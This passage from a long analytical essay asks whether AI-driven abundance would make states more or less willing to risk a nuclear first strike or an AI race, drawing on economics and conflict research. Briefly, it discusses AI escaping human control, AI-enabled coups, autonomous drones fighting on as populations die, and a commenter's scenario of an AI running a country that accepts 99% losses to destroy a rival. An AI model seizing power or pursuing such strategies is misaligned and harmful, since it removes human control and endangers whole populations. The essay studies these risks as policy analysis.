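Peace may also be less safe than the calculation assumes. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is almost statistically certain to fail in the long run. Suppose a leading state that holds back faces a probability b of ruin from a later war, and a successful strike would remove this danger. The risk of a failed strike that it would accept then rises from p* to p* + b(1 − p*).

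With b at 10%, the threshold rises from 6% to about 15% under logarithmic utility, and from 0.0044% to just over 10% under U = −1/c. A leader with the second utility function will take almost no risk to get richer, but it will still accept a risk to escape a larger one. Strongly diminishing utility makes a state avoid ruin, which favours restraint only if restraint is the safer course. A leader that expects the laggard to attack may not believe that restraint is safer.

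### The laggard's threshold

The same formula is much less reassuring when applied to the laggard. Suppose output grows a thousandfold and the laggard will receive 1% of it if it waits. That is 10 units, 20 times what it has today. A successful attack would give it half of the total, or 500 units, and a failed one would leave it with 0.05 units.

Under logarithmic utility, the laggard would accept a failure risk of about 42%, seven times the leader's threshold in the equal-sharing case. Under U = −1/c it would accept only about 0.5%, but that is still more than 100 times the leader's threshold. Under linear utility it would accept 98%. The laggard would accept these risks even after becoming 20 times richer, because success would make it 50 times richer again.

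Growth somewhat reduces the laggard's incentive to attack. If the economy stayed at its present size and the laggard's share shrank to 1%, it would have only 0.01, which is less than it would have after a failed attack, so it would attack whatever the odds. Growth gives the laggard something to lose, though perhaps not enough to deter it.

Giving the laggard a larger share would have a greater effect. The next table assumes thousandfold growth and logarithmic utility, with the leader receiving whatever the laggard does not. As before, a successful attack would give the laggard a 50% share, and a successful first strike would give the leader 90%.

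| Laggard's share if both keep the peace | Laggard's wealth compared with today | Failure risk the laggard would accept | Failure risk the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 times | 42% | None |
| 10% | 200 times | 17% | None |
| 30% | 600 times | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1,000 times | None | 6.0% |

If the laggard receives 1%, all the danger comes from the laggard, because the leader already has 99% and a war would leave it with less. Under an equal split, the danger comes from the leader, which has something to win while the laggard has nothing. With a split of around 70–30, both sides would accept only a low risk of retaliation, though not zero. This assumes the laggard trusts the leader to deliver the promised share. A laggard that expected its 30% to shrink to 1% would act as though it had been offered 1%.

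The laggard's calculation also depends on a successful attack winning it half of a vastly larger economy. If success only delayed the leader and preserved the laggard's present 0.5 units, a laggard that cared only about wealth would wait for the 10 units and not attack at all.

A rich state may, however, care about subordination as well as wealth. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on safeguards built into AI chips, includes a model in which being disempowered by a rival is as bad for a state as nuclear war. This assumption, which is similar to the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, makes U(no strike) equal to U(ruin) in the formula, so p* becomes 100%.

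The paper on AI chips assumes that losing the race is as bad as catastrophe. It calls this assumption unrealistic and adds that a more realistic model could make states somewhat more willing to break an agreement and race. The same change would make a laggard less willing to attack, because waiting would be more bearable. If subordination lay halfway in value between ruin and a successful attack, the laggard would accept up to a 50% chance of failure. If it lay nine-tenths of the way towards success, the laggard would accept up to 10%. These percentages depend on how the laggard's rulers expect to be treated under subordination, which is hard to infer from a forecast of economic growth.

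### What economists find when the risk is extinction

Economists have used similar calculations to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. Their models concern AI that escapes human control rather than nuclear retaliation, but the answer again depends heavily on how people value extra wealth.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has an illustrative 1% chance each year of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, society should run this AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer if they survived but carry about a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion index of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when survivors would be 57% richer and the total risk of extinction would have been 4%.

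Life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Jones starts from American estimates that put a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times a person's annual consumption. In the model, society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because ten is the ratio of the AI's 10% growth to its 1% risk. Under logarithmic utility, the value of life relative to consumption rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold to reach that point. With a risk-aversion index of 2, it need only grow by 57%.

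The logarithmic result is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the value of a year of life at which society should stop running the AI falls to five times annual consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run it at all.

A second model is closer to the decision to strike, because society runs a risk once and then lives with the outcome. The AI either raises annual growth from 2% to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once. The highest acceptable extinction risk is the same p* as before, with the value of extinction set to zero.

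In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) did a similar calculation for a benevolent planner deciding for humanity. In their model, AI takes over economic decisions and either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 1.75% a year to as much as 40%. The table shows their results for 30% growth and a planner who discounts the future at 3% a year.

| Index of relative risk aversion | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: infinite consumption | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
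|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 0.00115% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | – |

When the index is above 1, utility has a ceiling that even infinite consumption cannot raise it above, and Jones estimates that Americans are already fairly close to it. There is no ceiling if utility is logarithmic or less curved, so a large enough prize can justify almost any gamble.

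Growiec and Prettner consider an index of 1.5 realistic. At that level, their planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. They also warn that the decision may instead be made by a few political leaders or company executives, whose public behaviour suggests an unusually high tolerance for risk. A president with an index of 1 might accept risks that a population with an index of 2 would reject.

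The two models' results differ by a factor of more than 4,000 when the index is 2, mainly because the models use different values for death rather than different values for money. In Jones's model at that index, a person consuming about a seventh of today's American average would find life no better than death. Growiec and Prettner set that level much lower, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times higher than it. People in their model already have nearly all the utility possible, so they would accept almost no risk to gain more.

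The same sensitivity affects the leader's decision. Under U = −1/c with thousandfold growth, if a failed strike left the leader with half of its present wealth instead of a tenth, it would accept five times the risk of failure, 0.022% instead of 0.0044%. Both figures are tiny, but these thresholds shift too much with the assumptions to be treated as measurements. Growiec and Prettner add that economists estimate the index from individuals' behaviour, and that nobody knows whether it also describes how humanity should treat a risk to its survival.

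Greater abundance makes the society in Jones's model willing to accept more risk, but it makes the leader willing to accept less. Under near-logarithmic utility, making the AI's benefits infinite raises the risk that Jones's society would accept from 35% to 93%, whereas a thousandfold expansion lowers the risk that the leader would accept from 20% to 6%. The effects differ because Jones's society has to take the risk to get rich, while the leader will get rich anyway if it keeps the peace. A first strike would endanger the leader's abundance and could gain it only a larger share.

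The laggard is more like Jones's society. If the leader shares little, an attack may be the laggard's only way to become very rich, and it then becomes more attractive as total wealth grows. Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards, which is another reason to expect a poor laggard to take risks that a rich leader would refuse.

When the index is 2, the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's results rises from 4.9% to 29% if the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. This is because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. A leader trying to keep a laggard peaceful might therefore do better to offer it medicine than more goods, provided the laggard believed the medicine would keep coming.

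### Why states might race towards a shared disaster

In the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner, one decision-maker chooses for everyone, but rivals may choose differently than a single decision-maker would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a "suicide region" in which two rational states race to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by it.

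Tan's two states are identical and risk-neutral, so they value every unit of wealth equally. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case that state takes the whole prize, V. Otherwise a disaster occurs and each state loses D.

Deploying first is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. A state that waits while its rival deploys gets nothing if the AGI is safe and suffers the same disaster if it is not, so waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so a state does better to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

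Tan does not estimate any of these quantities, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, costs 1 unit to deploy and, if unsafe, would cause a disaster in which each state loses 100 units. A state will race to deploy once the prize exceeds 2 units, although deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 102. The suicide region is the range between those two figures. If each state would lose 1,000 units instead, states would still race once the prize exceeds 2, but deployment would be worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 1,002, so the suicide region would be larger.

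Tan concludes that governments' fear after a limited AI accident would not be enough to stop a race. The accident might even speed up the race if each state believed its own AI was safer than its rival's, because each would then want to deploy first to prevent the other from causing a disaster.

Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to deploy first, but a token share would not be enough. With the invented figures, the suicide region disappears if the state that deploys second receives about 49.5% of the prize, and an equal split removes every reason to deploy first. This argument for sharing does not depend on diminishing marginal utility, because the states in Tan's model value each additional unit of wealth as much as the last.

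The result depends on assuming that if one state holds back, its rival will go ahead with an equally dangerous system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which both states can pause. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses to work on safety progresses more slowly but causes no catastrophe if it wins. Holding back therefore reduces the danger in this model, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when a state compares racing with pausing.

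The formulas give thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning safely, for states to pause rather than race. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about who would win from a given lead. If a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state will pause if the other does. At about 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races. Between these thresholds, both would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.

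In an unequal race, a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both states follow the same policy will pause, even against a racing rival, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The state behind will keep racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the other state races, a problem Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". This matches the difference between the two sides' thresholds for attack.

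Roussel and colleagues, Jones, and Growiec and Prettner do not model a nuclear strike. Tan does so briefly, as a contrast to the AGI race. Unlike a state that stays out of the race, one that refrains from a nuclear first strike avoids the disaster, because the existing peace continues. With the same invented figures, but with π as the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, a state would strike only if the prize exceeded 102. More destructive retaliation would require a larger prize. Rearranging Tan's equation gives an acceptable failure risk of (V − I)/(V + D), which is the p* formula for a state with linear utility.

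The contrast depends on the rival also keeping the peace. If a leader expects an equally ruinous war even without striking first, the loss from ruin again cancels out when it compares striking with waiting.

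## Whose losses count when the decision is made

The calculations so far treat the leading state as one person, who would enjoy the abundance if the peace held and suffer if a first strike failed. In practice a president or a small circle of officials would give the order, and most of the people killed by retaliation would have had no say. If these rulers stand to gain more from victory than they would lose in defeat, a strike could be worth the risk to them even if it is a terrible bet for the country.

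### Rulers who gain more than they risk

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models this gap between rulers and countries. War costs each side a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. The ruler's "political bias", B, is their share of the country's winnings divided by their share of the wealth it puts at risk. A ruler who owns 1% of the country's wealth but would get 3% of the spoils has a bias of 3. The spoils can include fame, power or a better chance of re-election.

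If p is the country's chance of winning, its ruler wants war when

B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth)

The left side is the ruler's expected gain, and the right side is the ruler's expected loss. For two equally rich countries with even odds of winning, the condition becomes B > 1 + 2C/G. If war destroys 10% of each country's wealth and the winner takes 40% of the loser's, a ruler attacks only with a bias above 1.5. If war destroys half, the bias must exceed 3.5.

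Making both countries a thousand times richer multiplies both sides of the condition by a thousand, so it doesn't affect whether the condition holds. As before, abundance restrains a ruler only if extra wealth is worth less to the ruler as total wealth grows. The next table therefore adds bias to the earlier calculation of acceptable failure risk by multiplying what the ruler gains from winning by B. It assumes thousandfold growth, an equal split in peace and 90% of output after a successful strike.

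| How the ruler values wealth | B = 0.5 | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (index 1) | 3.1% | 6.0% | 16% | 39% |
| Index 1.4 | 0.27% | 0.54% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Index 2 | 0.0022% | 0.0044% | 0.013% | 0.044% |
| Only rank matters | 33% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

Under logarithmic utility, a bias of 4 cancels the effect of the thousandfold expansion and returns the acceptable risk to 20%. The same reversal takes a bias of about 26 at an index of 1.4, and about 1,100 at an index of 2. A ruler whose appetite for wealth fades quickly is therefore hard to tempt, even if other people would bear the losses from a mistake. Bias adds to the danger from a ruler who wants dominance, who is already easy to tempt.

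The theory does not give a realistic value of B for a nuclear war. B may be lower than for other wars, because a president who orders an invasion can stay safe in the capital, while nuclear retaliation might destroy it. Jackson and Morelli also allow for a bias below 1, for example when an elected politician fears that losing a war would mean losing office.

Bias also affects whether sharing can keep the peace. In the model, if neither ruler is biased, there is always a payment that both prefer to war, provided the recipient can commit to keeping the peace afterwards. If either is biased enough, no such payment may exist.

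A large payment can fail to prevent a war that a smaller one would have prevented. In one example, two countries each have 100 units of wealth, and one has a ruler with a bias of 4. A payment of 8 units would keep that ruler peaceful, but a payment of 10 would not, because the extra wealth raises the recipient's chance of winning from about 50% to 75%.

The prospect of payments also gives citizens a reason to choose aggressive leaders. In another example, a country whose ruler has a bias of 3 extracts 10 units from a rival with an unbiased ruler, but if both countries choose rulers with that bias, they go to war. A laggard's voters might likewise prefer a hawk if they thought one would get them a larger share of the abundance.

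### Why automation might widen the gap

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states look after their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, run the economy and serve in the army. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

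AI could weaken each of these ties. A government that taxed AI companies would depend less on its citizens' wages, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey. Better surveillance could help the government stop protests before they spread. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could remove that requirement.

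None of these writers applies the argument to a nuclear first strike, but one could do so using Jackson and Morelli's model. B would rise for a ruler who controlled an automated economy, because the ruler could keep more of the spoils of a war and would lose less revenue and security when citizens died.

Oil states offer some evidence, because their governments also get much of their income without taxing many workers. In *Petro-Aggression*, Jeff Colgan defines a petrostate as one whose net oil exports are worth at least 10% of its economic output. On average, petrostates get into militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war, over 50% more often than other states. One of his examples is Muammar Qaddafi's Libya, which clashed repeatedly with Chad from 1978 to 1987. According to the Wilson Center's account of his work, Libya's military spending reached 25% of revenue in some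 years, and Colgan thinks oil revenue gave Qaddafi political freedom that would have been hard to achieve without it.

Oil does not have this effect everywhere. In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010), Colgan proposed that petrostates are especially prone to start disputes when they have revolutionary governments, and tested this on data from 1945 to 2001. Oil money may therefore remove restraints on rulers who are already ambitious, without changing the aims of cautious ones. Norway became rich from oil and remained a peaceful democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI and urges governments to pass laws taxing it before they lose the incentive.

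Qaddafi's wars also did not expose Tripoli to nuclear attack. The evidence from oil states supports the claim that rulers who need their citizens less get into more conflicts, but most of those conflicts carried far smaller risks than a failed first strike would.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and see one another as expendable. Drones replace soldiers, and politicians who want to look tough have them programmed to respond automatically to violations. One violation triggers another until a global war kills almost everyone, and the drones keep fighting as the people of their own countries die. The scenario is a warning rather than a forecast, but it shows what war could look like if a state could keep fighting without living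 citizens.

Concern for the enemy's citizens can also restrain a leader. Cold War planners expected even a perfect disarming strike to kill tens of millions of people through fallout, and the leaders of both superpowers had serious humanitarian objections to starting a nuclear war. Pimpale argues that weapons accurate to within metres could destroy silos with much smaller explosions and little or no fallout. He estimates that such a strike could kill tens of thousands of people, which he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start. A ruler who cared about foreign lives would then have less reason to hold back, even if the leading state's own people were in as much danger as before.

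### Whether an automated economy could rebuild

A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that AI could make a country much less sensitive to retaliation, because the machines running it could be spread out and any destroyed AI system restored from a backup. An AI that controlled a country might accept losing 99% of its own side if it destroyed the enemy completely, since the surviving 1% could rebuild and expand unopposed. If rulers thought the same way, they would see the losses from a failed strike as temporary, and abundance would do much less to lower the risk they would accept.

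Fast growth matters so much to this objection because it greatly shortens recovery. An economy that has lost 99% of its output must grow a hundredfold to recover, which takes about 134 years at 3.5% a year. If a fully automated economy doubled every year, it would recover in less than seven years.

But the surviving 1% might not grow as fast as the whole did. In the growth equation Davidson uses, an economy's growth rate rises with its size. An economy that had been doubling every year and lost 99% of its output would restart at less than 1% growth and need more than a century to recover. Recovery would probably be faster than that, because the survivors would still have the old economy's designs and software, but slower than the estimated seven years, because the surviving 1% might not include everything the economy needs to reproduce itself.

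Countries that stayed out of the war would keep growing in the meantime. If a bystander started with a tenth of the leading state's output and also doubled its economy every year, it would be about ten times larger by the time the leading state had recovered. The reader's scenario avoids this problem by assuming that nobody is left to oppose the survivor, which would require destroying or disarming every other capable state.

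The essay's author accepted part of the objection. He replied that anyone who cares mainly about the distant future, can rebuild easily and tolerates risk needs only a modest military lead before attacking. Anyone who values things that already exist, such as living citizens, is much easier to threaten. He thinks a democratic United States would not use AI-enabled weapons to overpower China unless it was practically certain it would avoid a catastrophic response. He expects an authoritarian government to have fewer qualms, and a misaligned AI fewer still.

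He also worried that automation creates a "perverse strategic incentive" for rulers to stop caring about civilians. Once a country no longer needs its people to run its industry, and its main decision-makers are safe, those decision-makers can more easily trade civilian safety for strategic gain. He thought this was more likely to lead to reckless bargaining, for example over who controls more of the Moon's surface, than to a deliberate attempt to win a nuclear war. Rulers could then start a nuclear war by accident while trying to get a larger share of the abundance.

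If a ruler values machines more than people, however, a rival with 30 surviving warheads can threaten data centres and chip factories instead of cities. Deterrence would then depend on whether these sites were few enough for 30 warheads to destroy, and on how hard they would be to replace.

### What would have to survive

Software is the easiest part of an AI economy to preserve through a nuclear war. A trained AI model fits on ordinary storage drives, so a government could keep copies in a mine or on a ship. But the government would also need chips to run the model, electricity to power the chips and factories to replace whatever the war destroyed.

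Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, or about 0.5% per site on average. Thirty warheads aimed at 30 average sites would destroy about 15% of the world's total, and aiming at the largest sites would destroy more. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing power of almost 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and a site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of about a million. Some of the remaining 56% may also be in large sites that Epoch AI does not cover, which would make the world's AI computing power more vulnerable than it looks.

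These figures suggest that a small retaliation would leave a good deal of computing power intact. A larger one, such as the 250 warheads that Russia might have left after a 95% effective strike, could reach most of the big sites. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the largest sites are also becoming more valuable targets.

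An attacker can disable a data centre without hitting its computers, because it depends on local power, water and data lines (Vogt and Kollars 2026, *Data Center Warfare*, Modern War Institute). Some data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. A proposed campus in Utah would have its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station, which would free it from the public grid but give an attacker another fixed target. The large transformers that connect data centres to the grid are custom-made from a special steel with few suppliers, and Shai Magzimof, who writes about data centre engineering, notes that delivery can take more than a year even in peacetime.

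Chip factories are probably the hardest part to replace. Only a few plants, many of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. A leading state that lost access to both could keep running its surviving chips but could not quickly make more. An automated economy could rebuild only if it had already learned to make everything in this supply chain at home.

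Iran's missile and drone strikes in 2026 were a small test of how well data centres withstand attack. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Vogt and Kollars write, Iran hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which disrupted banks and payment services. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. But the strikes badly impaired several of the Emirates' zones at once, according to the consultancy BCG (2026), and Amazon advised customers to switch to backup systems and, where necessary, move to other regions. Services could continue because those regions still had working computers. Nuclear retaliation against the whole country might leave few places to move to.

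Dispersing data centres would make recovery more plausible. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* quotes Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, who thinks many small centres with scattered backups would be more resilient. They would also be harder to build, costlier to maintain and less effective. Companies build enormous sites partly because training a large model requires many chips working closely together. Dispersal also gives little protection against a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across a wide area.

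A government might find it fairly easy to disperse its AI industry. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so Washington could organise dispersal by negotiating with a few firms. It has done little to prepare so far. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reports that the American AI sector is not formally designated as critical infrastructure, and so lacks the asset mapping and protection standards that designation would bring.

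*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on an AI project would not kill large numbers of civilians. Cheap energy is already drawing construction to rural areas, where 67% of new American facilities are planned, according to Vogt and Kollars. But a government with remote data centres could choose to defend them and leave its cities exposed.

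The recovery objection is therefore weak for an AI economy like today's, which depends on a few factories and on engineers who live in cities. It would be much stronger for an economy in which machines spread across a continent did all the mining, building and power generation. If Shulman is right that threats to deterrence will appear at about the time growth accelerates, the leading state may not yet have built such an economy when it has to decide whether to strike.

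### Rulers with more to lose

AI could also make rulers more cautious. A ruler with secure wealth, excellent medicine and perhaps many more decades of life might refuse to risk them for a larger empire. This is conjecture, though it has some indirect support. Jackson and Morelli's model allows for rulers who fear losses more than they value gains, and Jones's work suggests that extra years of life keep their value better than extra consumption does.

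Longer life would not always make a ruler less willing to risk a first strike. Suppose a failed strike would kill the ruler, and a successful one would make every remaining year of the ruler's life 10% better. The ruler would accept a failure risk of about 9% with either 15 or 150 years left to live, because the gain and the loss grow in proportion. If success instead brought a place in history that the ruler valued as much as two extra years of life, the acceptable risk would fall from about 12% with 15 years left to 1.3% with 150.

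A ruler who expected to live longer would also face more years in which deterrence might fail. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the cumulative risk would be about 14% over 15 years and 78% over 150. A long-lived ruler who thought a first strike could end that danger might be more tempted by it than an old one who expected to die before the next crisis. But such a ruler would have just as much reason to seek a lasting agreement, if a rival could be trusted to keep it.

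## Whether prosperity has made states less willing to fight

It is hard to tell from history alone whether wealth makes governments more cautious. World output is roughly a hundred times what it was in 1820, and the richest countries have not fought one another since 1945. But both world wars happened during that growth, and the peace since 1945 may also have other causes, since most rich countries have had elected governments and either nuclear weapons or an ally that has them. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of wealth by comparing many pairs of countries, or by studying places that a change in world prices suddenly made richer or poorer.

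### Rich neighbours and distant rivals

The political scientist Erik Gartzke has made some of the boldest claims for prosperity. In *Economic Freedom and Peace* (2005), he called prosperity "sufficient to produce peace" and rated economic freedom about 50 times as effective as democracy at preventing violent conflict. That ratio is a poor measure of the size of the effect, because it becomes enormous whenever the estimate for democracy is close to zero.

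His fullest evidence came in a 2007 article, "The Capitalist Peace". For pairs of countries in each year from 1950 to 1992, he examined how militarized disputes were related to income per person, the openness of financial markets, the similarity of the two countries' foreign policies and their level of democracy. Democracy no longer had a clear effect once he included the other measures.

Gartzke found that richer neighbours had fewer disputes, which he attributes to the declining value of land. A modern economy depends on skills and capital that an occupier cannot easily use, and soldiers cost more in a rich country, so buying goods is cheaper than conquering the people who make them. But between distant countries, wealth was associated with more disputes, if anything, because rich states can afford to send forces far from home. The United States and China are an ocean apart, so the finding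 about neighbours applies less well to them.

Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, found that Gartzke's results depended on leaving out certain communist countries and all years before 1966, on regional controls, and on a mistake in controlling for time. Leaving out communist countries is a serious problem for studying nuclear rivalry, since one side of the Cold War was communist. But Dafoe was mainly defending the idea that democracies rarely fight each other, and his criticism doesn't settle whether wealth also reduces conflict or whether countries that stay at peace simply get richer.

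In *Capitalist Development and Civil War*, Mousseau (2012) attributes peace to market capitalism rather than to development itself. In his theory, people who earn their living through contracts with strangers want a state that protects everyone's contracts, and they lose when others are ruined. A country whose AI systems did nearly all the work could be very rich while few of its people earned their living this way.

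### Why growth can cancel out

Civil wars are more common in poor countries, and they tend to start when incomes fall. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, show that the popular explanation for both patterns, that poor people have little to lose by fighting, explains why wars start when incomes fall but not why they are more common in poor countries. People in a poor country give up less when they fight, but they also win less, so the country's level of wealth does not affect their decision.

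A simplified example shows why. Two groups each produce 1 unit this year, and each expects future output worth 4 units today. Fighting destroys half of this year's combined output. A group that attacks by surprise has a 55% chance of taking everything that remains, including all future output, and otherwise gets nothing. Peace is worth 1 + 4 = 5 to each group, and attacking is worth 0.55 × (1 + 8) = 4.95, so neither attacks.

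| Situation | Value of peace | Value of attacking | Value of attacking if war also destroys a tenth of future output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 5 | 4.95 | 4.51 |
| Bad year (present output falls to 0.7) | 4.7 | 4.79 | 4.35 |
| Present and future output both 1,000 times larger | 5,000 | 4,950 | 4,510 |
| Only future output 1,000 times larger | 4,001 | 4,401 | 3,961 |

In a bad year the groups fight, because they give up less output by fighting, while the future they are fighting over is worth as much as before. As in the earlier examples, making everything a thousand times larger does not change this. But expecting abundance that has not yet arrived has the same effect as a recession, because this year's output is tiny compared with the future wealth they could win.

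The last column is closer to nuclear war, which would destroy both present and future output. In the example, the prospect of losing just over 9% of future output is enough to keep the groups at peace, however large that output is. Diminishing marginal utility would make them even more cautious.

There is some evidence that economic downturns lead to civil conflict. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used changes in rainfall to identify falls in growth that conflict had not caused. In 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by half. The method works only if rainfall affects conflict mainly through the economy, and the researchers tried to rule out other routes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel add that downturns become more dangerous when neither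 side knows exactly how the economy is doing, because each then has more reason to fear an attack by the other.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Growth can raise what people give up to fight more than what they could win, or the reverse. When wages rise, people who join an armed group give up better jobs, while higher oil revenue mostly gives them more to steal. Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared these effects in Colombia's civil war between guerrillas, paramilitaries and the government. They checked whether violence changed more in places that produced a lot of a commodity when its world price changed. The final version, published in 2013, covers more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005.

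Growing coffee takes many workers, so when its price fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, wages and working hours fell in coffee-growing areas. Compared with other areas, the average coffee municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more war deaths as a result.

Oil production employs few workers. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14% in Colombia's average oil municipality. Some of the new wealth was easy to take. Thieves drilled many holes in the main pipeline, and the mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets.

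Sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco showed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold showed the same pattern as oil. Dube and Vargas also checked satellite images for a switch from coffee to coca, which might have explained the violence, and found none. But the study covered one country where armed groups were already recruiting, so the results are better evidence of how a war intensifies than of how one begins.

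### A check across many countries

In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) looked for similar effects in 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. They found that changes in export prices did not affect whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the countries were already at high risk. Rising prices were weakly associated with shorter and less deadly wars. This is evidence against the idea that rebels have more reason to fight for control of a richer state. Perhaps they don't because a richer state can also afford a stronger army.

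Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traced part of this result to how Bazzi and Blattman measured prices. They let each commodity's weight in a country's price index change with the country's exports. If a country exports less cotton as war approaches, the index changes even though world prices have not. Using the same data with fixed weights, Ciccone found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the change in farm prices reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30%.

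*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 88 estimates from 37 natural experiments. Commodity prices had no effect on average, but higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. Both effects were small. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil prices increased conflict by 0.010 standard deviations, and the same rise in farm prices reduced it by 0.021. When the researchers allowed the true effect to differ between studies, the oil estimate stayed the same, but the farm estimate shrank to 0.009 and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that seizable wealth such as oil causes fighting is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that good wages from farming prevent it.

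### Which kind of wealth AI would produce

Like oil, AI output would need few workers. Chips, robots and power stations would produce it, so a government that went to war would not have to pull many people out of productive jobs. By the reasoning of Dube and Vargas, this kind of growth raises the value of what a war could win more than it raises the value of the output lost by fighting.

How dangerous wealth is depends on whether anyone can take it by force. Ciccone cites research by Andersen and colleagues on 132 countries between 1962 and 2009, which found that rising oil prices made civil conflict worse where the oil lay onshore but reduced it where the oil lay offshore. Rebels can reach a well on land more easily than a platform at sea, and the government collects revenue from both. A data centre inside a nuclear-armed state is even harder to seize than an offshore platform, at least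 while deterrence holds. A rival that wants the software running there can try to steal a copy instead.

Automation could nevertheless make conquest profitable again. Gartzke explains peace between rich neighbours partly by the difficulty of exploiting a skilled population, whose members can flee or refuse to work. Captured robots might work for the conqueror, unless their owners had installed locks or destroyed them first.

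A nuclear first strike would be a poor way to capture a rival's factories, since it would destroy many of them. But it could give the attacker control over things the rival had been able to contest, such as disputed territory or the sun's energy in space. These would become more valuable as the technology to exploit them improved.

Growth can also make those who benefit from it less willing to fight and those who don't more willing. Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke's *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* found that in food-producing areas, higher food prices reduced fighting over territory, because farmers had more to lose by becoming soldiers. But higher prices increased fighting over the food itself, because people who had to buy it could no longer afford it. A lagging state that could see the leader's abundance and had to pay for access to it would be more like the buyers than the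 farmers.

### Governments that get rich suddenly

Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, reanalysed earlier data and found that the tendency of petrostates to get into more disputes than other states depends on the price of oil, with significantly more disputes when it is high. One would expect the opposite if governments became more careful as they gained more to lose. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because conflict between oil producers can push the price up.

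Colgan thinks oil can also restrain a government, because a war would interrupt a profitable trade. In his view, oil sales gave Venezuela a reason to avoid a complete break with the United States even when the two governments were hostile. But petrostates with revolutionary leaders have started disputes at more than three times the rate of comparable states without oil.

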